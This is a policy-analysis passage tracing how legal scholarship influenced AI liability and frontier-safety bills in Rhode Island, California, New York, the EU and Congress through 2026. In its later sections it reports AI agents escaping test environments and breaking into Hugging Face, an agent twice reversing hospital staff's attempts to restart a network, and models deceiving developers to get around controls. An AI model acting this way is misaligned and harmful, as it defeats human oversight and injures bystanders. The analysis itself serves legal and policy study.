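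H5224 is a much smaller change than Weil had proposed in 2024. It omits that plan's compulsory insurance and larger punitive damages, so it does not address developers who cannot pay the damages they owe. Its strict liability is also milder than the kind that applies to blasting, where the company pays even if there was no wrongdoing. H5224 applies only if the AI's conduct would have been wrongful by human standards. The closest existing doctrine is *respondeat superior*, under which a careful employer pays for an employee's wrongs. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil called it speculative to apply that doctrine to AI, because courts would first need a theory under which a program can commit a tort. H5224 would provide that theory by statute without making the program a legal person.

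Weil told The Cognitive Revolution in July 2025 that he had helped write two very similar bills, working with Gu and, in New York, with Assemblyman Alex Bores to introduce them. He and the legislators chose to leave out deliberate misuse, and he said he "really designed this" to target AI systems that misbehave on their own. He thinks developers should be liable for some misuse too, but he had watched opponents of SB 1047 compare AI companies to the makers of steak knives. It is easier to defend the principle that a company should pay when its system does something the user never intended.

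The evidence for the bills is therefore of the strongest grade, drafting or consultation. Only Weil has described his part in the drafting firsthand, but the public record fits his account. The sponsors' press release, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), quotes him in support, and in February he sent the House Judiciary Committee written testimony, signed as a professor at Touro. He had joined the board of an advocacy group the month before, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil*, which adds that he regularly consults with legislators.

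In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, Weil (2025) repeated his criticism that under negligence law, probably neither the user nor the developer has to pay when a careful user's AI system injures a bystander. He also stressed that the bill required nothing of developers before an accident. He did not mention catastrophe, extinction or punitive damages. The sponsors spoke of "accidental harm" and of driverless cars in Texas. Bliss had found that advocates spoke differently to officials, and his testimony looks like an example. The bills show that a scholar of catastrophic risk could get a rule before a legislature, but they are weak evidence that the argument about catastrophe persuaded anyone there.

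### Objections and a second attempt

Business groups opposed H5224. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) argued that a model's original developer often cannot see or control how other companies use it, and that each company should answer for the steps it controls. It also told the committee that Newsom had vetoed "similar legislation" in California. The California bill, SB 1047, defines the largest models in the same way as H5224, but the two bills have little else in common, since SB 1047 would have imposed duties before any harm occurred.

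Gilrein (2025), writing for the technology trade association TechNet, pointed out that the bill never defined "user of the model". The criticism is fair, because who counts as a user determines who can claim and whose foresight matters. Gilrein also warned that no company would publish a large model if it had to pay for whatever others did with it. That overstates the effect, since the bill excludes conduct that a user, or a company that modified the model, intended or could have anticipated. But a developer could still be liable if someone innocently adapted a published model and it then caused harm.

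Gilrein asked the committee to hold the bill for further study. The Senate Judiciary Committee held the companion bill for further study on 18 March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). A bill held this way in Rhode Island usually waits, often permanently, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the companion bill as dead on 20 June.

Representative Lauren Carson, H5224's lead sponsor, tried again in February 2026 with H8052. The new text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the computing threshold, so it also applies to small developers, and it lets injured users claim. But it makes the two defences "absolute", so they defeat claims under existing law too. This would leave some of the victims the bill is meant to help worse off. For example, a person injured by a driverless car because of a fault that its maker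 knew about and could have repaired cheaply might win a negligence case at present. Under H8052, that person could lose if the car drove as well as a careful human.

The text also seems unfinished, because it grants the defences to developers of a "covered model", a term the new version no longer defines. Weil's account of his work predates this version, so it doesn't show whether he contributed to the changes. The House Judiciary Committee held H8052 for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

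### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first state bill on catastrophic AI risk to reach a governor. The version that passed in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also included harm on that scale from an AI system that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill gave no number for mass casualties.

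Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that the model did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have been barred from releasing a model that created such a risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

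The state's Attorney General could sue if a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeated violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. A court could also disregard the formal separation between companies in a group if they had unreasonably structured the group to avoid liability, which addressed one way a company can become judgment-proof.

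According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the bill mostly clarified a duty of care that tort law already imposed on developers. Weil agreed that it created little new liability. That is right about compensation after an accident, but the bill would also have let the state act before anyone was hurt, and it would have required annual audits, which have no equivalent in negligence law. The Attorney General could have sought punitive damages only under California's existing rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud, and the bill did not include Weil's idea of charging a careful company for a catastrophe that did not happen.

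An earlier version of the bill required the safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. By August the standard was "reasonable care", which courts have interpreted for well over a century. Tort law plainly influenced the bill, but every lawyer knows the phrase, so its use is weak evidence that tort scholars had any influence.

One detail is closer to the scholarship. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how rigorously the developer investigated the model's risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues had suggested in May 2024 that legislatures treat such investigations as evidence of care. Their suggestion came early enough to have influenced this detail, but the only evidence that it did is the similarity between the two.

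The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites other sources in its case for urgent action: the open letters of 2023, a federal risk management framework and a passage from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had hosted law professors at the 2023 workshop. This shared supporter could explain why the professors and the bill had similar ideas, even if neither borrowed from the other.

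Legal academics also took public positions on SB 1047 after its main features were settled. Only three weeks before the bill passed, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, was one of the four signatories. Zac Henderson, a visiting assistant professor, feared that the paperwork would burden small companies and strengthen the largest, according to UC Law SF's *Cal AI Safety Bill Expert Advisory* (2024). But most small companies would have escaped the duties because they could not spend $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on modifying one. This evidence shows only that SB 1047 resembled legal scholarship, not that scholarship influenced it.

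### The veto and the turn to disclosure

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict rules to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

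The first objection is a reason to cover more models, while the second would exempt many uses of the models already covered. The second resembles IBM's advice to regulate only the uses of AI, and it is open to the same reply from Arbel, Tokson and Lin, that nobody can control every use of a model once it is public.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a scholar of administrative law and former justice of the California Supreme Court. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations.

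SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. For each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The phrase "due care" appears only in the opening findings, where the Legislature says that safety will depend partly on it.

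A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, though the public would at least be able to see that the plan was weak. If every other large developer's plan described a particular safeguard, someone injured by a model without it would also have good evidence in court of what reasonable care required. Scherer had described roughly this process in 2017, in which courts turn an industry's written practice into a legal duty.

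SB 53's definition of catastrophe changed during drafting. In July 2025 the threshold was more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final act lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the damage figure. It also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that escaped control and damaged only computers would not qualify on that ground.

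SB 53's findings cite the Working Group and its report, and a legal scholar helped lead the group. Committee staff also described the bill as an attempt to implement the report. The report's influence had limits, however. In July the committee added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, because the Working Group had recommended third-party assessments, but by September the bill no longer required them. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among many changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that must publish a plan.

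The new act also did not meet Newsom's first objection to the earlier bill. It still identifies frontier models by computing power, and its main duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. In the findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk, but it leaves them to future legislation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still revising SB 53. *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that the bill set its thresholds for catastrophe at more than 100 people dead or injured, or over $1 billion in economic damage. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt detailed safety protocols and report serious violations of them. The newsletter Material Tech puts the maximum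 penalty at $30 million. The governor signed the act in December, and a 2026 amendment replaced its definition of catastrophe with California's.

| Bill | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million or more | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Adopt safety protocols and report serious problems |
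| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Publish a safety protocol |
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publish a safety plan and follow it |

The findings in the two California bills do not explain these numbers, and legal scholarship is not an obvious source for them. Weil's examples, for example, involve a million deaths or a trillion dollars. Still, a low threshold makes practical sense for a disclosure law, because a company that looks for ways its model could kill 51 people will probably find some ways it could kill many more.

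Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, also worked with Weil on New York's liability bill. Weil claimed a part only in the liability bill, and the RAISE Act does not use his approach. The best-documented influence on the act is SB 1047. According to National Law Review, that bill's failure partly shaped the act, which omitted some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as the requirement to be able to shut a model down. The evidence again shows that the act resembles legal scholarship but does not establish that scholarship influenced it.

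### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Another California bill of 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, would have reduced developers' liability. The state would have approved private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications on a voluntary basis. According to Material Tech, the owner of a certified model would have gained broad protection against claims for personal injury and property damage.

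The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Kolt had favoured a version of their scheme, in which private regulators compete to achieve goals that the government sets. The main difference is that Hadfield and Clark would require companies to hire a licensed regulator, whereas SB 813 would have attracted them with protection from lawsuits.

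Hadfield's connection with the bill went beyond this similarity. The nonprofit Fathom co-sponsored it, according to Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*. The host of The Cognitive Revolution had interviewed Hadfield alongside someone from Fathom and described them as the people behind the private governance idea. Hadfield also signed Fathom's *Open Letter* to California's lawmakers supporting the bill. These links make it likely that she was consulted, but they do not prove that she worked on the text.

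Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig all supported SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to penalties. The next year, they all signed a letter supporting a bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits. Their support for both bills suggests that they wanted some action on AI safety more than any particular legal doctrine.

Weil objected that the shield would bind people who had never chosen to rely on a certified product. Unlike a customer, a pedestrian cannot compare certifiers and avoid a careless one. A driverless car, for example, might sometimes have to choose between a small risk to its passengers and a larger one to people on the road. Buyers will tend to prefer the car that protects them, and a certifier that wants carmakers' business has little reason to object. If the car then hits a pedestrian, the shield would prevent the pedestrian from suing the car's developer.

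Supporters can answer that the state would supervise the certifiers and could withdraw their approval. That would help if officials could recognise a lax certifier before an accident, but the reason for using private experts was that AI safety is hard to judge. Weil and the bill's supporters discussed a compromise in which developers without a certificate would face strict liability. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he could perhaps support this if the shield covered only claims by users. As far as he knew, the idea was never added to the bill, which had not become law by the end of 2025.

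In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a narrower liability shield, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would have protected developers from many lawsuits over errors in AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published technical information about their models. A doctor may be able to judge from that information when to trust a tool, but a patient can't and would depend on the doctor's care and insurance. This exchange of immunity for openness somewhat resembles Ball's proposal for private governance, but such bargains were common in 2025, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection.

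### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must be able to spread at scale, and it can come from a model's wide reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or money, so a model that made hiring unfair across the continent might qualify. This leaves more room for the harms that Calo and Kaminski wrote about than any of the American definitions.

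Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are broad, so the EU's AI Office organised the drafting of a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to explain how companies can fulfil them. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks that companies must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three of the four closely match the dangers in California's act.

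LawAI reports that its director, Christoph Winter, gave the AI Office legal advice on the code. He also testified before the European Parliament and recommended law-following AI and more capacity for the AI Office. If LawAI's account is accurate, the evidence of influence on the code is of the strongest grade, drafting or consultation. LawAI does not identify any passage that Winter changed, and he may have advised on the code without influencing the act itself.

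Scholars can also influence a law after it has passed, by interpreting it. In 2026 LawAI and a programme at the University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, with Winter as general editor. A legal commentary explains a statute provision by provision, and European lawyers and judges often consult one when a text is unclear. This one starts with the chapter on general-purpose models. Its contributors try to set out the strongest arguments for each reading and say which they prefer, if any. That openness is useful because Winter is now interpreting rules that he helped officials put into practice. He knows them well, but he may find it harder than an outsider to conclude that the code is based on a misreading of the act.

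### The 2025 fight over preemption

Federal preemption could have undone most of the American bills at once. The ten-year moratorium that Weil and Kevin Frazier argued over in June 2025 was part of a large budget bill. Senators softened it to let states keep regulating at the risk of losing some federal money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

Such a lopsided vote is poor evidence that either scholar persuaded anyone, because senators had many other reasons to vote as they did, including their states' own laws on children's safety and consumer protection. Weil welcomed the result but expected Republicans in Congress and technology investors to try again with something narrower.

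The next attempt was an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also called for a legislative proposal to replace state rules with national ones.

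An executive order directs federal officials and cannot by itself cancel a state law. To stop California from enforcing SB 53, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the act violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. Conditions on federal grants also generally need authority from Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI examined such problems in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, one of three pieces by Bullock on preemption that LawAI published that December. LawAI's staff also discussed the order with news organisations including CNN and the Financial Times. This commentary followed the order, so it does not show that scholars influenced it, though a state's lawyers could use such an analysis to defend a law.

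Another of Bullock's pieces concerns "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. The distinction matters for the scholars' proposals because, if Congress displaced only laws written specially for AI, an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence case, and a judge could still decide that training a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. But such a statute could displace Rhode Island's bill and SB 53, which apply only to AI. State legislators have reason to be careful about objecting to preemption in principle, because SB 53 itself prevents California's cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models.

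## 2026: federal bills and lawsuits after the AI agent incidents

President Trump's order of December 2025 called for a national law to replace state rules on AI. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of such a law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. By December 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several companies' test environments, none of the three leading federal bills would displace stronger state laws.

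### The FRONTIER Act and the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, as LawAI recounts.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Erin Houchin mentions an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week". The sponsors had already written the bill, which grew out of the June draft, but the escape gave them a better argument for it. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July.

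Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the July version. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duties grow with the company:

- Every such developer must publish a report on each new model and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
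- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed private evaluator.

The evaluator decides whether the developer has done enough about catastrophic risk by judging whether the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Weil had complained that courts in negligence cases rarely consider whether an activity is worth its danger. The bill requires that judgment but leaves it to a firm the developer chooses. The arrangement is also closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets than California's SB 813 was, because the largest companies would have to hire an evaluator.

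Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90. The final order would need a written finding, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Such safeguards were missing when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, but they could still cite another reason, such as espionage. The short time limits should make it harder for a developer to claim that the government has taken its property.

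The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control and, unlike SB 53, it apparently doesn't require that somebody be hurt. The bill is less clear about incidents that begin in tests. A developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around controls only if this happened "outside a designed evaluation". That exception makes sense for an experiment that invites deception, but a company might also try to use it when agents leave the experiment and attack somebody else.

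The July version would have displaced SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. It exempted generally applicable laws, so victims could still have brought ordinary negligence claims. It might also have allowed a state liability bill like Rhode Island's, since the state rules it displaced covered transparency, audits and incident reports.

### How advocates used the incidents

On 24 August, LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held an event on the incidents. A policy manager from Hugging Face gave the technical presentation. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on American law, called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, more information about how companies use models internally, and a government able to respond. Much of this was already in the FRONTIER Act, but the incidents added urgency, and Arnold wanted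 the measures in place "before the next major incident".

The keynote speaker, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act. That same day, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill and have a committee vote on it in September. Subramanyam was therefore in contact with LawAI's lawyers while he was seeking an amendment, but he may have wanted it before the event, so the contact does not show that they suggested it.

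Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other advocacy groups went further in a letter to the Senate on 16 September (ARI, 2026). The signatories cite the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as proof that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They ask for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go beyond federal law. They include the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which represent consumers, families and the public on much more ordinary matters. Calo had expected concern about extinction to compete with concern about present harms, but this letter includes both, as it also mentions protecting children from chatbots.

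Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were then considering a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care had been central to SB 1047. But the Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a step the advocates opposed.

### The Senate hearing on civil and criminal liability

On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. But most of the subcommittee's other Republicans stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

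Hawley had announced a bill the day before. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it by 1 October. The bill would hold developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

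Hawley's own example was an AI agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. In the nine hospitals' case, the recklessness standard might not help the families much. They could prove recklessness if the company's engineers had watched the agent override restarts in testing and the company had sold it anyway. If the company had merely tested too little, it would have been careless but perhaps not reckless, and the families would do better under existing negligence law. The bill therefore adds most where existing law gives victims no claim, and it could do harm if a court read it as replacing the negligence standard.

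Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor known for work on privacy, was the legal scholar among the five witnesses. He told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. He considered criminal law less promising, because hacking statutes often require proof of intent and legislators wrote them for human offenders. He also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

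Ayres and Balkin make a similar point about intent, but their solution, a standard of reasonable care, suits a lawsuit for damages better than a prosecution. Ordinary tort law can make a careless company pay for a break-in, but convicting its managers of a crime that none of them intended would be much more drastic. Hawley's bill avoids this difficulty when a user sends an agent to steal. It is less clear who could be convicted under the bill for the attack on Hugging Face, which no person appears to have ordered.

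Ohm's appearance counts as testimony, the second grade of evidence, and is the clearest case in 2026 of a law professor recommending a liability rule to Congress. But Hawley had announced the bill before Ohm spoke, and it uses a recklessness standard, while Ohm recommended strict liability.

The Trump administration also favoured liability, but for nearly the opposite reason. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Weil had also preferred liability to licensing, but because he thought legislatures could fix its gaps, and without those fixes the preference becomes a reason to do nothing. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak to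 cover AI agents, and that few precedents settle how careful developers must be or how they should share blame with users.

On 9 October, after a breach at Anthropic, the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately, without saying what would happen if they did not. By December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

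### The proposals compared

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills of early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table adds the July version of the FRONTIER Act and three proposals that use other tools or come from outside Congress.

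| Proposal | Sponsor | Legal tool | Definition of catastrophe | State law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion or more in property damage | Displaces state laws on the same subjects | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
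| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan (D) | Private evaluators and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | No new figure reported | Leaves stronger laws in force | Pending, without Obernolte as a sponsor |
| CLAIM Act | Rep. Trahan (D) | Easier lawsuits by third parties against developers | No figure reported | Not reported | Draft, published 7 October |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | A licence before release | No figure reported | Leaves stronger laws in force | Introduced |
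| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, developer liability | "Serious and immediate danger", for emergency powers | Sets a minimum that states can exceed | Discussion draft, published 2 December |
| Anthropic's draft | None in Congress | Registered evaluators; power to block a model only for an imminent risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Displaces some laws | Leaked 16 October; partial rewrite promised |
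| Model product liability bill | Future of Life Institute | Product liability | No threshold | Adds to existing state claims | Model text for state legislatures |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of these to the licensing schemes that Arbel, Tokson and Lin wanted in 2024. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, so it might mainly add a clear legal basis.

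The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people involved in the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the government ban fully automated AI research. No earlier federal bill had directly addressed the danger of such research. The draft states this power explicitly, which should help against a challenge under the major questions doctrine. A judge who wanted to revive the nondelegation doctrine could still ask how the regulator should decide what rate of growth is too fast.

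Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Maloy's support matters because it had mainly been Republicans who wanted federal law to preempt state laws.

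### Fifty people or $1 billion

The numbers in Anthropic's draft almost certainly come from California's SB 53, directly or through another bill. Politico obtained the draft and published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico found that the draft's language mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53. Both texts use the same two figures and tie the risk to a short list of causes, such as biological weapons and models that escape control. California settled on 50 people only late in its drafting, so Anthropic's lawyers are unlikely to have arrived at the same pair of figures independently.

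They need not have copied the definition from California, because New York had adopted it in March and the FRONTIER Act used nearly the same one in July. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act also both require an evaluator who finds an imminent risk to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Anthropic told Politico that its draft set out a framework it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. The House sponsors may therefore have borrowed from Anthropic, or Anthropic from them.

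SB 53 uses the threshold to decide what a company must plan for, so a low number widens the company's duty. Anthropic's draft uses it to decide when the government may block a model, and also requires the risk to be imminent. If evaluators give a model a 5 percent chance of helping someone kill a million people within three years, the expected loss is 50,000 lives, a thousand times the threshold. A judge might well still find that the risk is not imminent. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same weakness, but it matters less there because the Secretary acts first and defends the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a court, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

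Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is. That is plausible, given how quickly the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline with an export order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting such orders, and a fair complaint about how the government had made that one. The FRONTIER Act addresses the complaint without requiring the government to go to court first. After the criticism, Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

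### New rules for injured bystanders

The CLAIM Act, Trahan's companion to the FRONTIER Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). On the day Trahan released it, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. The SAFE AI Act also has a liability rule, which holds a developer responsible for actions against third parties that nobody intended its model to take.

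Both rules resemble the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to write, which also protects bystanders. The resemblance is closer than most because ordinary product liability does not single bystanders out. But a congressional aide could have designed the same rule from news of the recent Hugging Face break-in, in which an agent harmed a bystander though nobody had told it to attack.

The Future of Life Institute took a more traditional approach in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from July 2026. The bill declares that a frontier AI model is a product and its developer a manufacturer. That would settle whether courts should treat AI models as products, a question that had hindered many claims. The bill defines a frontier model partly by what the model could do without meaningful human control, such as causing death or disrupting critical infrastructure.

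In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider how well the developer tested it and guarded it against misuse and theft, and whether a person could have stopped it in practice. A shutdown control that is impractical to use would not excuse the developer. The families in the hospital case could point out that the agent twice reversed the staff's attempts to restart the network.

The families could also sue several companies at once. Under joint and several liability, a court can order any company whose acts or omissions helped cause the harm to pay all the damages, and that company then has to recover the others' shares from them. If a small software firm had built the agent on a large developer's model and could not pay $600 million, the families could try to collect from the developer. This reduces the judgment-proof problem for a disaster that kills sixty people but does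 little for one that kills a million.

The bill partly addresses the concern that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers. Poor testing makes a developer's product more likely to count as legally defective, and a court can assume the worst if the developer has not kept its test records for six years. But those records would include any decision to release a model despite a known risk, which is evidence a victim's lawyer would want. A company would therefore have to weigh the risk of keeping damaging records against the risk of having none.

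The model bill also says that an AI model is not a legal person, and that a company cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. This prevents the people responsible from blaming the machine, a tactic Karnow described in 1996. Following a regulation or an industry standard would not be a complete defence either, so the bill conflicts with proposals to grant immunity in exchange for certification.

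### Scholars behind the federal proposals

There is less evidence of scholars' influence on these texts than on Rhode Island's. Representative Scott Peters thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the FRONTIER Act but named none of them. LawAI published a commentary on the June draft, which was released to get reactions, but nobody has identified a clause that changed because of it. Don Beyer said in November that the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking advice from "experts and safety leaders", but he didn't name them either. No legal scholar is documented as having helped draft the CLAIM Act or the MONITOR Act. The Future of Life Institute's bill cites no scholarship and lists a member of the institute's staff as the contact.

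Scholars were easier to find among the critics of Anthropic's draft. Hashim links to posts opposing it, including one by Alex Bores, the New York legislator, and one from an account that appears to belong to Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale.

The evidence that legal scholarship shaped the federal proposals is mostly that they resemble it, which is weaker than the evidence for the earlier state bills. This may be partly because Congress no longer needed to consult law reviews. By 2026 its staff could copy definitions from California, ask companies for drafts, and call on full-time lawyers at think tanks and advocacy groups, some of whom had absorbed the scholarship years before.

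### California's suit against OpenAI

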